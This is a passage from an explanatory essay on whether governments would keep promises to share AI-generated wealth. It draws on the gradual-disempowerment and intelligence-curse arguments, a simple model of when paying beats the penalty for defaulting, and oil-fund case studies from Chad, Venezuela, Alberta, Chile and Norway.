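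They add defences against engineered pandemics and cyberattacks, partly because they fear that a disaster would lead governments to seize control of AI. They also want campaign finance reform and faster courts and legislatures. Near the end of the series they recommend preparing a sovereign wealth fund with stakes in highly automated companies and a fixed percentage for citizens, or a constitutional duty to meet basic needs. This recommendation is surprising given their doubts about institutions, but it makes sense if the fund is a backup for a public that has kept some power by other means.

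Kulveit and colleagues would tax AI income too, and spend some of the money on keeping humans involved in important sectors. They also suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests at machine speed. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, since companies and countries would have more reason to evade a limit the more they lost by obeying it. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

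### Whether voters could prevent it

The obvious reply is that people who lose their jobs keep their votes. In the first version of *The Intelligence Curse* (January 2025), Drago agreed that in healthy democracies "the ballot box could beat the intelligence curse", but expected the outcome to become fixed within one to five years of AI surpassing people at most work. Pensioners are good evidence for the reply, because they do little paid work and democracies still spend heavily on them, in large part because they vote. Voters would also fight harder to keep existing schools than people in a poor oil state can fight to get new ones.

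Kulveit and colleagues answer that a government loses less by weakening elections when it doesn't need the voters for anything else. Today's pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state does need, so the pensioners' success can't show how voters would fare without such allies.

Another objection is that culture and law can resist economic incentives. Drago and Laine agree that they can for a while, but think technology has the stronger effect in the long run. They cite ancient warfare, in which a small elite with bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield because bronze was scarce. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole infantries, and power and wealth spread more widely. Others expect AI to make everyone so rich that a little charity would be enough. Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition between states have no natural limit, and that people without power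 should worry about how long the charity will last.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* more broadly. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes resistance. Jedlička expects people to organise against AI, possibly causing serious social conflict, and thinks this could slow or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and states to get better at suppressing protest. The disagreement is partly about timing, because people who organise while employers and armies still need them have much more bargaining power.

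Researchers also disagree about whether AI makes repression easy. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities because able subordinates might overthrow them, and that their states govern badly as a result. With Bruce Schneier, Gunitsky argues that AI could let a dictator watch subordinates more closely or replace them. But Gunitsky is wary of the idea, and begins with Stanisław Lem's story of a robot king who merges with his whole capital city so that nobody is left to betray him, but whose own dreams then plot against him. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, likewise argue that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

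AI may also help citizens hold their government to account. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) describes it as a crucial tool of repression that also helps activists to organise and makes corruption harder to hide. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. This would help voters catch a government that quietly underpaid a dividend, but they would still need some way to punish it. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* treats this balance of power between citizens and government as a more fundamental problem than misinformation.

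All of this assumes that AI income reaches the state. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union and finds that automation could raise output by 12 percent and still strain public budgets if services grow with demand. The strain would come from income shifting from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly, and it would be greater where foreigners owned the new machines, because much of the income would escape tax. Governments might then cut schools and benefits because they couldn't afford them, even if they still cared about their citizens.

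## The case that rules hold only where breaking them is costly

Drago and Laine distrust funds because they expect AI to change what governments want. Some economists and political scientists have a similar distrust but don't rely on that assumption. They think governments have only ever kept expensive promises when breaking them would have hurt the government more than keeping them, and that a rule's wording matters mainly because it affects how much a government would suffer for breaking it.

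### When a government will pay

Suppose a government owes a region a fixed share s of its resource revenue R every year, for a yearly payment of sR. If the government stops paying, the region and its allies impose a cost P on it every year, starting the following year. P could consist of strikes, lost votes, court orders or frozen loans, valued at whatever the government would pay to avoid them. Governments care less about later years than about the present one, so let d be the weight they give to next year. At d = 0.9, a $1 loss counts as 90 cents today if it comes next year and 81 cents if it comes the year after.

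Paying for ever costs the government sR + d·sR + d²·sR and so on, which adds up to sR/(1 − d). Stopping for ever costs it dP + d²P + d³P and so on, which adds up to dP/(1 − d). The government pays only if the first sum is no larger than the second. The divisor is the same in both, so the condition is

sR ≤ dP

The table shows how large the yearly penalty must be before the government prefers to pay a 13 percent share, the minimum that Nigeria's constitution guarantees to its oil-producing states.

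| Revenue (R) | Weight on next year (d) | Payment owed (sR) | Smallest sufficient penalty (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 13 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 13 | 26 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 130 | 144 |

A leader with an even chance of losing office might well use a weight of 0.5, because a successor would suffer the penalty if the leader lost.

A government can therefore break a promise it once kept, even if neither the law nor its character has changed. Suppose P is 20 and d is 0.9, so the government will pay up to 18. When revenue is 100, it owes 13 and pays. If revenue doubles, it owes 26 and stops paying. It would also stop paying at a revenue of 100 if P, the region's power to hurt it, fell to 14, because dP would then be only 12.6. Drago and Laine expect AI to cause both changes at once, giving governments more money and leaving workers with less power.

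A short boom threatens the rule less than a lasting one. With the same numbers, a permanent rise in revenue of about 39 percent is enough to end the payments. But if the government expects revenue to fall back to 100 after one exceptional year, revenue in that year would have to be nearly five times its normal level to make stopping worthwhile, because the penalty would continue long after the boom. This is consistent with the experience of many resource-exporting countries between 2003 and 2008, when spending rules came under pressure as officials increasingly treated high prices as permanent (Ossowski 2013, *Fiscal Rules and Resource Funds in Nonrenewable Resource Exporting Countries*).

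Growth in revenue doesn't weaken the rule if the penalty grows in proportion. If a region's workers can shut down a fifth of oil production, the penalty P is 20 percent of revenue and dP is 18 percent, which exceeds the 13 percent share whether revenue is 100 or 1,000.

The condition explains crises less well because it treats a dollar as equally valuable in every year. It implies that if revenue halves to 50, the promise becomes easier to keep because the government owes only 6.5. But a government struggling to pay nurses may value each dollar three times as much as before. The payment is then equivalent to 19.5, and if the slump looks permanent, P must be at least 21.7 for the promise to hold.

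### Why politicians can't simply make a better deal

In private business, people often eliminate waste by bargaining. The Coase theorem holds that if bargaining costs nothing and contracts are enforceable, the parties will reach an efficient result no matter who starts with the legal rights. One might expect the same in politics. If a ruler is wasting oil money, the people who lose by it could offer the ruler part of the gain from spending it well, leaving everyone better off.

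Acemoglu (2003), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, explains why such deals so often fail. Private contracts work because a court can enforce them, but nobody can enforce the state's own promises. A ruler who stays in power can take back whatever the deal gave away. If the ruler instead gives up power in return for a pension, the new government has no reason to keep paying someone who can no longer threaten it. Both sides foresee this, so they keep the wasteful arrangement. A laboratory experiment described in *The Political Coase Theorem* supports the general idea, because groups reached better outcomes when the players had more ways to commit themselves.

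If Acemoglu is right, a statute that promises citizens a dividend adds little unless it also gives somebody the power to punish those who repeal it. Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson apply the same reasoning to the spread of voting in nineteenth-century Europe. They argue that elites who feared revolution gave poorer people the vote because those people would not have believed a mere promise of redistribution.

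Humphreys and Sandbu (2007), in *The Political Economy of Natural Resource Funds*, apply similar reasoning to oil. They first point out that the economic case for saving oil money does not by itself justify a fund, because a government that wants to save can use an ordinary account, and one that does not want to save has an incentive to raid the fund.

Their model has two political parties, each of which cares more about its own supporters than about the other party's. The party in power decides how much of the country's oil savings to spend now, knowing that its rival may win office and control the rest. Suppose it values a dollar it spends itself at $1 and a dollar its rival spends at 20 cents. If it has an even chance of losing office, a saved dollar is worth only 60 cents to it, so it spends too much now. The temptation to overspend grows as the government becomes less secure and the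 country more deeply divided, and each problem makes the other worse.

A cap on spending doesn't remove the temptation to spend. The party in power loses by obeying the cap, so Humphreys and Sandbu expect it to ignore or change it. They think a guarantee about what future governments will buy with the money would work better. If the rival could credibly promise to spend in a way that the first party valued at 80 cents on the dollar, a saved dollar would be worth 90 cents, and the first party would be much more willing to save. As in Acemoglu's argument, it is difficult to make that promise credible.

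They suggest several ways to do this, most of which give a veto to someone with different interests. The main opposition party might have to approve withdrawals, or one chamber of the legislature could set the total while the other decided how to spend it. For countries with weak courts, they propose an international clearing house, financed by rich countries, that would hold the money and refuse any withdrawal that broke the agreed terms. It could also freeze the account after a coup, so plotters would have less to gain.

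### Chad and the World Bank

Chad had already tried relying on outsiders to enforce its oil-revenue rules. It was one of the poorest countries in the world, with a history of civil war, when oil companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to develop its southern oil fields in the 1990s. The companies would build a pipeline through Cameroon only in partnership with an international development agency, which gave the World Bank unusual influence over how Chad would spend the income.

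According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), Chad's 1999 oil revenue law put 10 percent of royalties and dividends into a fund for future generations and gave 5 percent of royalties to the producing region. About 85 percent of the remainder had to go to agreed priorities such as health and education. The oil companies paid the money into a London account over which the World Bank had some control, and a committee that included civil society representatives reviewed the spending.

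From the start, the law did not cover the bonuses that companies paid when they signed contracts. Humphreys and Sandbu report that the government spent this money on the military.

Oil income began arriving in late 2003, earlier than planned and in much larger amounts because prices had risen. In 2005 the government asked the Bank to agree to changes in the law. The Bank refused, and on 29 December the government changed the law anyway, abolishing the future generations fund. It also added arms to the list of priorities, according to GlobalCapital's *no oil on troubled waters*.

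A week later the Bank imposed the penalty by suspending about $124 million in payments and withholding new loans and grants, as Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006) reported. It also froze the London account, which was the more powerful measure because it cut the government off from its own oil money. But Chad could retaliate, and in April 2006, after rebels had attacked the capital, it threatened to stop oil production, which would also have hurt the companies and their customers. Under a new agreement in July, Chad was to spend 70 percent of its whole budget on priority sectors, but it missed that target by a wide margin. In September 2008 it repaid the Bank's outstanding pipeline loans early, and the Bank withdrew, stating that the arrangements "were not working" (Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008)).

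The condition explains the timing well. Chad's government collected about $112 million in 2000 and more than $2 billion in 2008, nearly 90 percent of it from oil. A tenth of that oil income would have been roughly $180 million a year, although the original tenth applied only to royalties and dividends. The $65.7 million that Chad repaid was about twelve days' revenue. By then the Bank had lost its best threat, which was to keep the pipeline from being built, much as an oil company loses leverage in an obsolescing bargain once it has invested.

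The Independent Evaluation Group, which evaluates the Bank's work, blames the failure mainly on a lack of government commitment. The government blames the war, including fighting that spilled over from Darfur in neighbouring Sudan. Both explanations fit the claim that rules hold only where breaking them is costly, because a president with rebels near the capital will care little about what a lender might do next year.

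The evaluators judge the rules less harshly than this history might suggest. They find that even though the promise was broken, more money went to the priority sectors than would have without the Bank, and the producing region's share was comparatively well spent. But much of the extra money went into infrastructure at inflated prices, and some new facilities could not operate because the government had not budgeted for supplies. The evaluators also think the percentages were too rigid, and that looser targets with stronger reviews might have worked better. They doubt that any design could have succeeded against the government's wishes.

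### Venezuela and Alberta

No foreign lender oversaw the stabilisation fund that Venezuela created in 1998. The government was to deposit oil income when prices were high and withdraw it when they fell. Ossowski counts Venezuela among the countries that kept changing the price or revenue level that triggered deposits. In 1999 and 2000 the government had to borrow to make its required deposits, and it paid more interest on the debt than the fund earned. It then suspended the fund's operations several times. By the end of 2003, after a coup attempt and a long oil strike, little of the money was left.

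The borrowing shows that a government can follow a deposit rule and still save nothing. If it puts $1 billion into a fund and borrows $1 billion to replace the money, the country is no richer, and it has to pay the difference between the interest on the loan and the fund's earnings. Algeria and Gabon also made deposits while carrying costly debt. *The controversy over oil funds* (2002), a letter to the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development*, argued that funds can succeed with safeguards such as a cap on all borrowing. A cap would prevent the government from borrowing to replace its deposits, but a government that wanted the money could break that rule too.

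Such rules have also failed in places without coups, civil war or weak courts. The Canadian province of Alberta created its Heritage Savings Trust Fund in 1976 and put 30 percent of its oil and gas revenue into it. The legislature changed the law to halve the share to 15 percent in the early 1980s, and changed it again to stop the deposits in 1987, after oil prices had collapsed, so nobody broke the law.

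Alberta does not fit Humphreys and Sandbu's model well. The same party governed the province from 1971 to 2015, so it had little reason to fear that a rival would spend its savings, and the model predicts that it would save patiently. The simpler condition explains Alberta better, because the taxpayers and public employees whom a tighter budget would have hurt could vote, and the future Albertans who lost most could not.

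Stopping the deposits was also defensible as economic policy. If the province had kept saving while it ran deficits, it would have been borrowing to fill its own fund, as Venezuela did. Ossowski argues against rigid deposit rules for this reason. Breaking such a rule harms the people to whom the government made the promise, but it may still be sensible for the budget as a whole.

### What comparisons across countries show

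Because three or four failures can't show how funds and rules perform in general, economists have compared resource-exporting countries that have them with those that don't. They usually measure how closely government spending follows the price of oil. If a fund works, spending should rise less in a boom and fall less in a slump.

Two early IMF studies were discouraging. *Review of the Experience with Oil Stabilization and Savings Funds* (Fasano, 2000) found a mixed record across Norway, Chile, Alaska, Venezuela, Kuwait and Oman, partly because governments had trouble keeping to their own rules. *Stabilization and Savings Funds for Nonrenewable Resources* (Ossowski, Barnett and colleagues, 2001) found that several governments had bypassed or changed their rules, and that the rules did not seem to have limited spending effectively.

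The second study also found that some of the countries with funds kept their spending steadier than countries without them, but had already done so before they set up their funds. Governments choose whether to have a fund, and disciplined ones may be more likely to want one, which is a problem for all this research. Suppose a cautious government spends 20 cents of each extra dollar of oil income and a careless one spends 60. If only the cautious government creates a fund, a comparison will show a 40-cent gap in the fund's favour, even if the fund changed nothing.

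The bias could also run in the opposite direction. Carpantier and Vermeulen count 22 countries that have established a sovereign wealth fund since 1998, half with autocratic or less democratic governments. If governments with poor spending records are setting up many of the newer funds, a simple comparison could hide a fund's benefits.

Later studies reached different conclusions. In a 2008 study of about 30 oil exporters, Ossowski, Villafuerte, Medas and Thomas found that neither funds nor fiscal rules had a statistically significant effect on spending or on how closely it followed oil revenue. Arezki and Ismail found in 2010 that fiscal rules did little to slow everyday spending in booms. When prices fell, the rules may have led to deeper cuts in public investment, which is the spending an oil state most needs to protect.

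*Fiscal Policy in Oil-exporting Countries* reviews research with more favourable results. Asik examined 29 oil exporters from 1980 to 2012 and found that funds made spending steadier and less dependent on the oil cycle. Coutinho and colleagues found that spending depended less on the oil cycle in countries with a fund and in more democratic countries. Shabsigh and Ilahi studied 15 countries from 1973 to 2003 and linked funds to steadier prices and money supply, but this is only indirect evidence about spending.

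Humphreys and Sandbu studied checks and balances rather than funds, using data from 91 countries. Government spending barely responded to oil sales where a legislature, coalition partners or other independent groups could restrain the government, but where such restraints were few, a doubling of oil sales raised government consumption by 9.2 percent on average. If oil paid for a fifth of that consumption before the doubling, the government would spend 46 percent of the extra money within a year.

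This is good evidence that politicians save when somebody can stop them from spending. It is not conclusive, because countries with strong checks tend to differ from others in wealth and history, so the selection problem applies here too. Asik also found no significant link between the quality of institutions and how well governments managed their budgets.

Compliance with a rule can be misleading too. During the boom of 2003 to 2008, governments in countries including Azerbaijan, Ecuador and Equatorial Guinea relaxed, ignored or abolished limits on spending or on the budget balance excluding resource income. Limits on the overall budget balance survived better, according to Ossowski. But rising oil income let governments meet these limits while spending much of the windfall, so much of this compliance took little restraint. When revenue fell in 2009 and 2010, Mexico relaxed and then suspended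 its rule, and Alberta suspended its own.

Nearly all of these studies measure how steady spending was, and none of those described here tested whether promised payments reached the people entitled to them. A fund could steady the budget while a region or a group of citizens got nothing. Even the favourable results are therefore only partial evidence about how well such rules would work for an AI dividend.

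### How a rule can raise the cost of breaking it

Defenders of formal rules can accept that rules hold only where breaking them has consequences and still think they are worth having. A rule helps voters see a breach, which they must do before they can punish it. If an AI fund's formula implies $1,030 a person and the legislature pays $600, anyone can work out that the payment is $430 short. Voters couldn't calculate a shortfall from a promise to use AI income "for the benefit of all."

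Humphreys and Sandbu make this argument themselves. In their model, a government overspends less when voters know more about how much money remains. They add that rival parties who expect to alternate in office may restrain themselves because each fears the other will retaliate. On this view, a clear rule lets both parties agree on who broke it, so it can matter even if no court would enforce it.

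Chile, the world's largest copper producer, is the best example. Since 2001 its governments have set their spending by a structural balance rule, which bases the budget on an estimate of normal income. One panel of outside experts estimates the long-run price of copper, and another estimates the economy's normal level of output. Suppose copper brings in $10 billion at this year's price but would bring in $6 billion at the long-run price. The government plans its spending as if it had received $6 billion, and saves the other $4 billion or uses it to repay debt. If the price later falls below the estimate, the government can spend more than it receives.

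The panels matter because a finance minister left to make the decision would be tempted to treat high copper prices as permanent. Critics can also compare the minister's budget with a published number. During the copper boom, protesters and some politicians demanded that President Michelle Bachelet spend the savings. The government mostly refused, and when the financial crisis came it had billions of dollars for tax cuts, public works and payments to poor families. Bachelet's popularity rose sharply before she left office in 2010, so in this case voters seem to have rewarded the restraint.

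Ossowski reports that Chile met its rule throughout the boom, and that the rule had consensus and political support. But the government eased the target in the boom's last year. This qualifies Chile's record, because a government that can lower its target can comply while saving less. Still, Chile's government had to announce the change, and its savings were large enough to help when the slump came.

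Chile also already had the conditions Humphreys and Sandbu would look for, including competitive elections, a capable finance ministry and an opposition able to challenge the government. These may explain its success as much as the rule does. Ecuador had weaker institutions, and its experience suggests that visibility is not enough without strong ones. Its oil fund published its transactions almost as they happened, and the central bank, which managed the money under contract, could refuse improper withdrawals. But the government abolished the fund in 2005, after about three years.

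Even in Chile, public scrutiny has not always been enough of a penalty to make the government follow its fiscal rule. The government missed its structural balance target in both 2023 and 2024, and the independent fiscal council created in 2019 to monitor the rule reported this publicly.

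## Whether a spending limit can hold for decades: Norway

Norway has limited what it spends from its oil fund since 2001, under governments of both left and right, though no court could have enforced the limit. The limit has outlasted the stricter rules that Chad, Venezuela and Alberta wrote into law, which makes it some of the best evidence that a country can save a windfall for decades. But the fund has grown so quickly that governments have rarely had to cut anything to stay within the limit, and nobody knows how Norwegian politicians would behave if they had to.

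### How the money moves

Norway's parliament, the Storting, created the fund in 1990, and the first deposit followed in 1996. According to the Centre for Public Impact, the fund is an account at the central bank, Norges Bank, rather than a separate institution, and the finance ministry formally owns it. It has been called the Government Pension Fund Global since 2006, although no individual has a pension claim on it.

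The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund (Statens pensjonsfond)* explains that all the state's petroleum income goes into the fund, and the Storting transfers back enough to cover the gap in the rest of the budget. For 2026, the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Preserving Norway’s strong foundation in a turbulent world* (2026) expects the government to spend 2,191 billion kroner (NOK) outside the petroleum sector and collect NOK 1,724 billion from ordinary taxes and other non-oil income. The fund covers the difference of about NOK 466 billion, called the non-oil deficit. Oil and gas should bring in NOK 686 billion after costs, so the fund should keep about NOK 219 billion of that income, in addition to its investment returns.

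This arrangement prevents a government from borrowing to make its required deposits, as Venezuela's did. In Norway, a larger deficit in the ordinary budget means a smaller addition to the fund, so anyone can see how much the country is really saving.

The fiscal rule of 2001 limits the size of the deficit. Under the rule, spending from the fund should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. If a fund of NOK 100 earns 3 percent more than inflation and the government spends NOK 3, the fund keeps its purchasing power and the government can do the same every year indefinitely. The government originally expected a return of 4 percent but lowered the figure to 3 percent in 2017, after what Norway's News in English calls several years of coaxing from the central bank.

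The government checks whether it is following the rule using the structural non-oil deficit, which is the budget gap without oil income, adjusted for the business cycle and unusual items. The adjustment can be large. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*, the original 2026 budget expected a transfer of NOK 452.2 billion from the fund, but reported fund spending, measured by the structural deficit, of NOK 579.4 billion. Most of the difference came from a change in the timing of tax payments, which brought in a one-off NOK 94.2 billion that year. Without the adjustment, a government could have used this income to pay for permanent programmes and still appeared to be under the limit.

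### A promise without a penalty

Jens Stoltenberg's first government set out the rule in a 2001 white paper, which a broad majority in the Storting endorsed. The rule is not in the constitution or in the *Government Pension Fund Act*, which governs the fund. Section 7 of the act requires only that the money go to the state budget and that the Storting vote for the transfer. A simple majority could vote to spend 6 percent of the fund next year without giving anyone grounds to sue.

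The rule is also flexible. Governments may spend more than the expected return in a slump, and they should adjust spending over several years after a large change in the fund's value. The phrase "over time" sets no deadline for returning to 3 percent. This flexibility makes a breach hard to prove, but it also means governments do not have to choose between following a rigid rule in a slump and abandoning it, as Alberta did in the 1980s.

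The rule does provide a single percentage that newspapers report with every budget. Norway's finance ministry calculates it, whereas Chile leaves the most important estimates to outside experts. A panel of economists, the Advisory Panel on Fiscal Policy Analysis, comments on the Norwegian government's choices each year but can only criticise them.

### Crises and booms

Spending was above 4 percent in the rule's first few years, when share prices had fallen and the economy was weak. The 2008 financial crisis was a bigger test. The fund lost 23 percent on its investments that year, and in January 2009 Stoltenberg, who was again prime minister, proposed a NOK 20 billion stimulus package that took spending above 4 percent. The 2011 budget brought spending back within the limit.

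The fund's value in kroner rose during 2008, from about NOK 2.0 trillion to NOK 2.3 trillion, so that year doesn't show that the rule can survive a fall in the fund's value. Oil income kept arriving, and the krone weakened, which made the fund's foreign investments worth more in kroner.

The oil price fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to below $30 in January 2016. This badly hurt the oil industry but did not lower the spending limit, which depends on the value of the fund rather than the year's oil income. The government also had plenty of room under the limit. The 2014 budget, written before the fall, planned to spend NOK 135 billion, NOK 54 billion below the limit, according to AmCham Norway's *Norway Heats Up as Wealth Fund Nears $1 Trillion*. That was about 2.9 percent of the fund, when the rule allowed 4 percent. In 2016 the state withdrew more than it deposited for the first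 time, by about NOK 100 billion, but still stayed under the limit. The fund had meanwhile grown by half, from NOK 5.0 trillion at the end of 2013 to NOK 7.5 trillion at the end of 2015.

In 2020 the government exceeded 3 percent to pay for its response to the pandemic. Blöchliger and Jin, in the OECD's 2026 survey of Norway, say the emergency required violating the long-term norm, and they count the ability to do this among the framework's strengths. Øystein Olsen, then governor of the central bank, urged politicians to withdraw only 2 percent once the crisis was over. Withdrawals did not fall that low, but they were back to 2.6 percent by 2024.

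Norway also restrained its spending when petroleum revenue rose in 2026, which many oil states have failed to do in similar conditions. War in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and between October 2025 and May 2026 the finance ministry raised its forecast of 2026 petroleum cash flow by NOK 164 billion but hardly changed its figure for fund spending. The Storting did cut fuel taxes by NOK 5.5 billion, and the government proposed another NOK 10 billion for electricity support, but higher estimates of ordinary tax revenue and company dividends helped cover the cost.

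The fund did not lose much of its value in kroner for long in any of these episodes. Its value in kroner has never fallen by more than about 3 percent over a calendar year. Even in 2022, when its investments lost 14 percent, record petroleum income and a weaker krone offset the loss.

### Bargaining over the budget

Ordinary politics strains the rule less severely but more regularly. In May 2025 the government raised its planned fund spending for the year from NOK 460.1 billion to NOK 542.4 billion to pay for support to Ukraine and other priorities, according to Reuters' *Norway to raise 2025 wealth fund spending to $52 billion* (2025). The 18 percent increase still fitted within the rule. Actual spending was lower, at NOK 510.6 billion.

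Labour has governed since then without a majority, so it needs the votes of smaller parties. *Støre averted a budget 'crisis'* (Norway's News in English, 2025) reported that two of Labour's four negotiating partners withheld their support from the 2026 budget in December 2025 before Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister, averted the crisis. The adopted budget contained about NOK 4.5 billion more fund spending than the government had proposed.

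The parties also funded over NOK 5 billion of the agreement less visibly, by using one-off income and reversing provisions for losses. *Utvalgets pressemelding 2026* (2026), from the advisory panel Finanspolitikkutvalget, described these as selective changes to estimates that went against the intention of the rule. The sum was less than 1 percent of fund spending, so it did no real damage. But it shows how politicians can spend more while respecting a percentage limit, by changing what counts towards it.

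For 2027 the government proposed spending NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7 percent of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). On 25 November 2026 Labour and its partners announced an agreement that added NOK 7.4 billion. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026) lists the parties' gains, including more money for hospitals and local councils, cheaper diesel, lower childcare fees and a monthly public transport pass for NOK 499.

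| Budget | Fund spending (NOK billion) | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 412.3 | 2.6% |
| 2025, actual | 510.6 | 2.6% |
| 2026, proposed in October 2025 | 579.4 | 2.8% |
| 2026, adopted in December 2025 | 584 | 2.8% |
| 2026, revised in May 2026 | 579 | 2.7% |
| 2027, proposed in October 2026 | 608.4 | 2.7% |
| 2027, after the November 2026 agreement | 615.8 | about 2.7% |

The extra NOK 7.4 billion barely affects the percentage, because the fund is now worth around NOK 22.5 trillion. At 3 percent, the parties could have added about NOK 60 billion more.

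### A steady percentage of a growing fund

The share of the fund that Norway spends hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, but the amount rose by 40 percent, or 30 percent after inflation. About NOK 144 billion of the NOK 167 billion increase came from applying the 2024 percentage to a larger fund. A government that follows the rule can spend much more whenever share prices do well, without having to raise taxes or win support for a higher limit.

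Fund money paid for 3 percent of public spending in 2001, according to Blöchliger and Jin. For 2026, the government proposed using NOK 579.4 billion of fund money, equal to 26.8 percent of budget spending and 13.1 percent of mainland trend GDP, the normal output of the Norwegian economy without oil, gas and shipping.

Suppose the fund then fell by 30 percent. Its value would drop from the NOK 20,500 billion assumed in the budget to NOK 14,350 billion, and the 3 percent limit would drop to NOK 430.5 billion. Planned spending would be NOK 149 billion above the limit, although nobody had decided to spend more. To get back to 3 percent, the government would have to find savings or new taxes worth nearly 7 percent of the budget, or more than NOK 26,000 per resident. In 2001 the same percentage fall would have cost less than 1 percent of the budget.

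A fall of that size is quite possible. The fund had just over 70 percent of its money in shares at the end of 2020, and with that mix a drop of about 43 percent in share prices would be enough even if its other investments held their value. In early 2025 the fund lost about a tenth of its value in two months, before recovering. Norway has largely exchanged the risk of low oil prices for the risk of a stock market crash. Stoltenberg, who returned to government as finance minister in 2025, has warned that a fall in global shares could cost the country around NOK 2,000 billion, while a 10 percent rise in the oil price would add only about NOK 400 billion to its wealth, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norway prepares for spending cuts*.

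The rule would let a government spread the adjustment over several years. If it took five, each budget would need about NOK 30 billion in savings, assuming the fund did not recover. The ministry also tries to leave a margin below 3 percent, because governments raise spending quickly in a crisis and cut it slowly afterwards. If they spent 3 percent in every normal year, they would exceed 3 percent on average. The ministry estimates that 2.7 percent in normal times is about right. For example, three years at 2.7 percent and one crisis year at 3.9 percent average exactly 3 percent.

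The 2026 budget was already above that level, at 2.8 percent, in a year when the ministry saw no need for fiscal policy to boost the economy. The figure fell to 2.7 percent in May, mainly because the fund was worth more than the budget had assumed.

In the IMF study *Enhancing Norway's Fiscal Framework*, Vargas (2025) finds the same pattern over a longer period. Norwegian budgets help steady the economy when output rises or falls, but they also loosen when the fund is unusually valuable. When the fund's value exceeded its trend by 10 percent of mainland GDP, the structural deficit grew by about 0.2 percent of GDP. The estimate uses only 23 years of data, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Vargas also cites a 2019 study by Hilde Bjørnland and Leif Anders Thorsrud, which concluded that Norwegian budgets had followed commodity prices more closely since the rule began.

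### Whether to add a second limit

The IMF and the OECD both advise Norway to keep the 3 percent rule and add a limit on total spending. Vargas suggests letting non-oil spending grow only as fast as the mainland economy normally can. The budget would then not grow just because a stock market boom had enlarged the fund. A crash would also do less harm, because the government would have been spending well below 3 percent beforehand.

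Sweden sets a ceiling on central government spending three years ahead, and Finland and Denmark also have multi-year ceilings. Blöchliger and Jin think Ireland is a useful example because its revenue is as volatile as Norway's, and they credit Ireland's spending rule with largely ending its habit of spending more in booms.

The advisory panel has suggested a different limit based on the fund's cash income from dividends, interest and rent, which fluctuates less than share prices. This limit would also be much tighter if the government applied it strictly, since the ministry expects interest and dividends of NOK 428 billion in 2026, about NOK 150 billion less than planned spending from the fund. Blöchliger and Jin object that such a limit could prevent the government from running a large enough deficit in a recession.

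There are also reasonable arguments against changing the framework. Voters understand a single percentage, and a second rule would make it harder to see who had broken which rule. Some worry that ministries would treat a multi-year ceiling as an amount they were entitled to spend. A ceiling would also need an exception for emergencies such as the war in Ukraine, for which Norway budgeted NOK 85 billion in 2026. Parties would argue about what qualified. Vargas expects political resistance to anything that seems to restrict access to the fund.

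Blöchliger and Jin record "No action taken" on the OECD's earlier advice to adopt a spending rule. The government has started publishing projections for three further years, and the ministry wrote in the 2026 budget that studying other ways of applying the rule might be useful. The advisory panel is still asking for a thorough review.

The case for acting soon rests on the expected decline in oil money. With no change in policy, Blöchliger and Jin project that the fund will peak in 2033 and shrink from about 400 percent of GDP today to around 110 percent in 2060. Pensions and health care will meanwhile cost more, and the deficit would reach 5.6 percent of the fund by 2040, almost twice what the rule permits. To stay at 3 percent, governments would have to improve the budget balance by between 0.15 and 0.4 percent of GDP every year, which no Norwegian government has yet had to do for long.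 Most of the effort would fall in the coming decade.

### What the fund may own

The spending rule does not stop politicians from influencing what the fund buys. The law does remove one large temptation by requiring the fund to invest outside Norway, so ministers can't use it to rescue a shipyard in their constituency. A separate pension fund invests closer to home, but it is only about 2 percent as large.

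Parties can still press the fund to sell foreign shares for ethical reasons. During the negotiations in late 2025, the Socialist Left party (SV) tried to make the fund sell its investments in Israel. It failed, although the final budget included NOK 1 billion in aid for Gaza, according to The Local's *Cheaper transport and dental care* (2025). The month before, the Storting had ordered a review of the fund's ethical guidelines and paused new exclusions during the review. The government feared that the existing guidelines might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

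SV and its allies argue that Norwegians own the fund and should not profit from serious abuses, and the fund has had ethical guidelines since 2004 for much the same reason. Exclusions pose a problem for a savings rule because their cost doesn't appear in the budget, so nobody has to cover it in the year of the decision. If a set of exclusions lowered the fund's return by a tenth of a percentage point, the country would lose about NOK 21 billion a year, nearly three times the extra spending agreed in November 2026.

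### Whether Norway has kept its promise

Norway's fiscal rule is still in force. The government's *Revidert nasjonalbudsjett 2026* (2026) states that budget policy is based on the rule, and the only major change to it, in 2017, made it stricter.

Governments have mostly followed the spending rule, though its flexibility makes this easy. They exceeded the percentage in the early 2000s, around 2009 and during the pandemic, but the rule allows this in bad times, and each time they came back down. The manoeuvre in the 2026 budget agreement departed slightly from the rule's purpose.

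It is harder to say whether recipients got what they were promised, because nobody is owed a payment. The rule benefits future Norwegians by preserving the fund's value. So far the fund has more than kept its value, growing enormously from new oil money and investment returns, but whether this lasts will be clearer by 2060.

### Why the rule has survived

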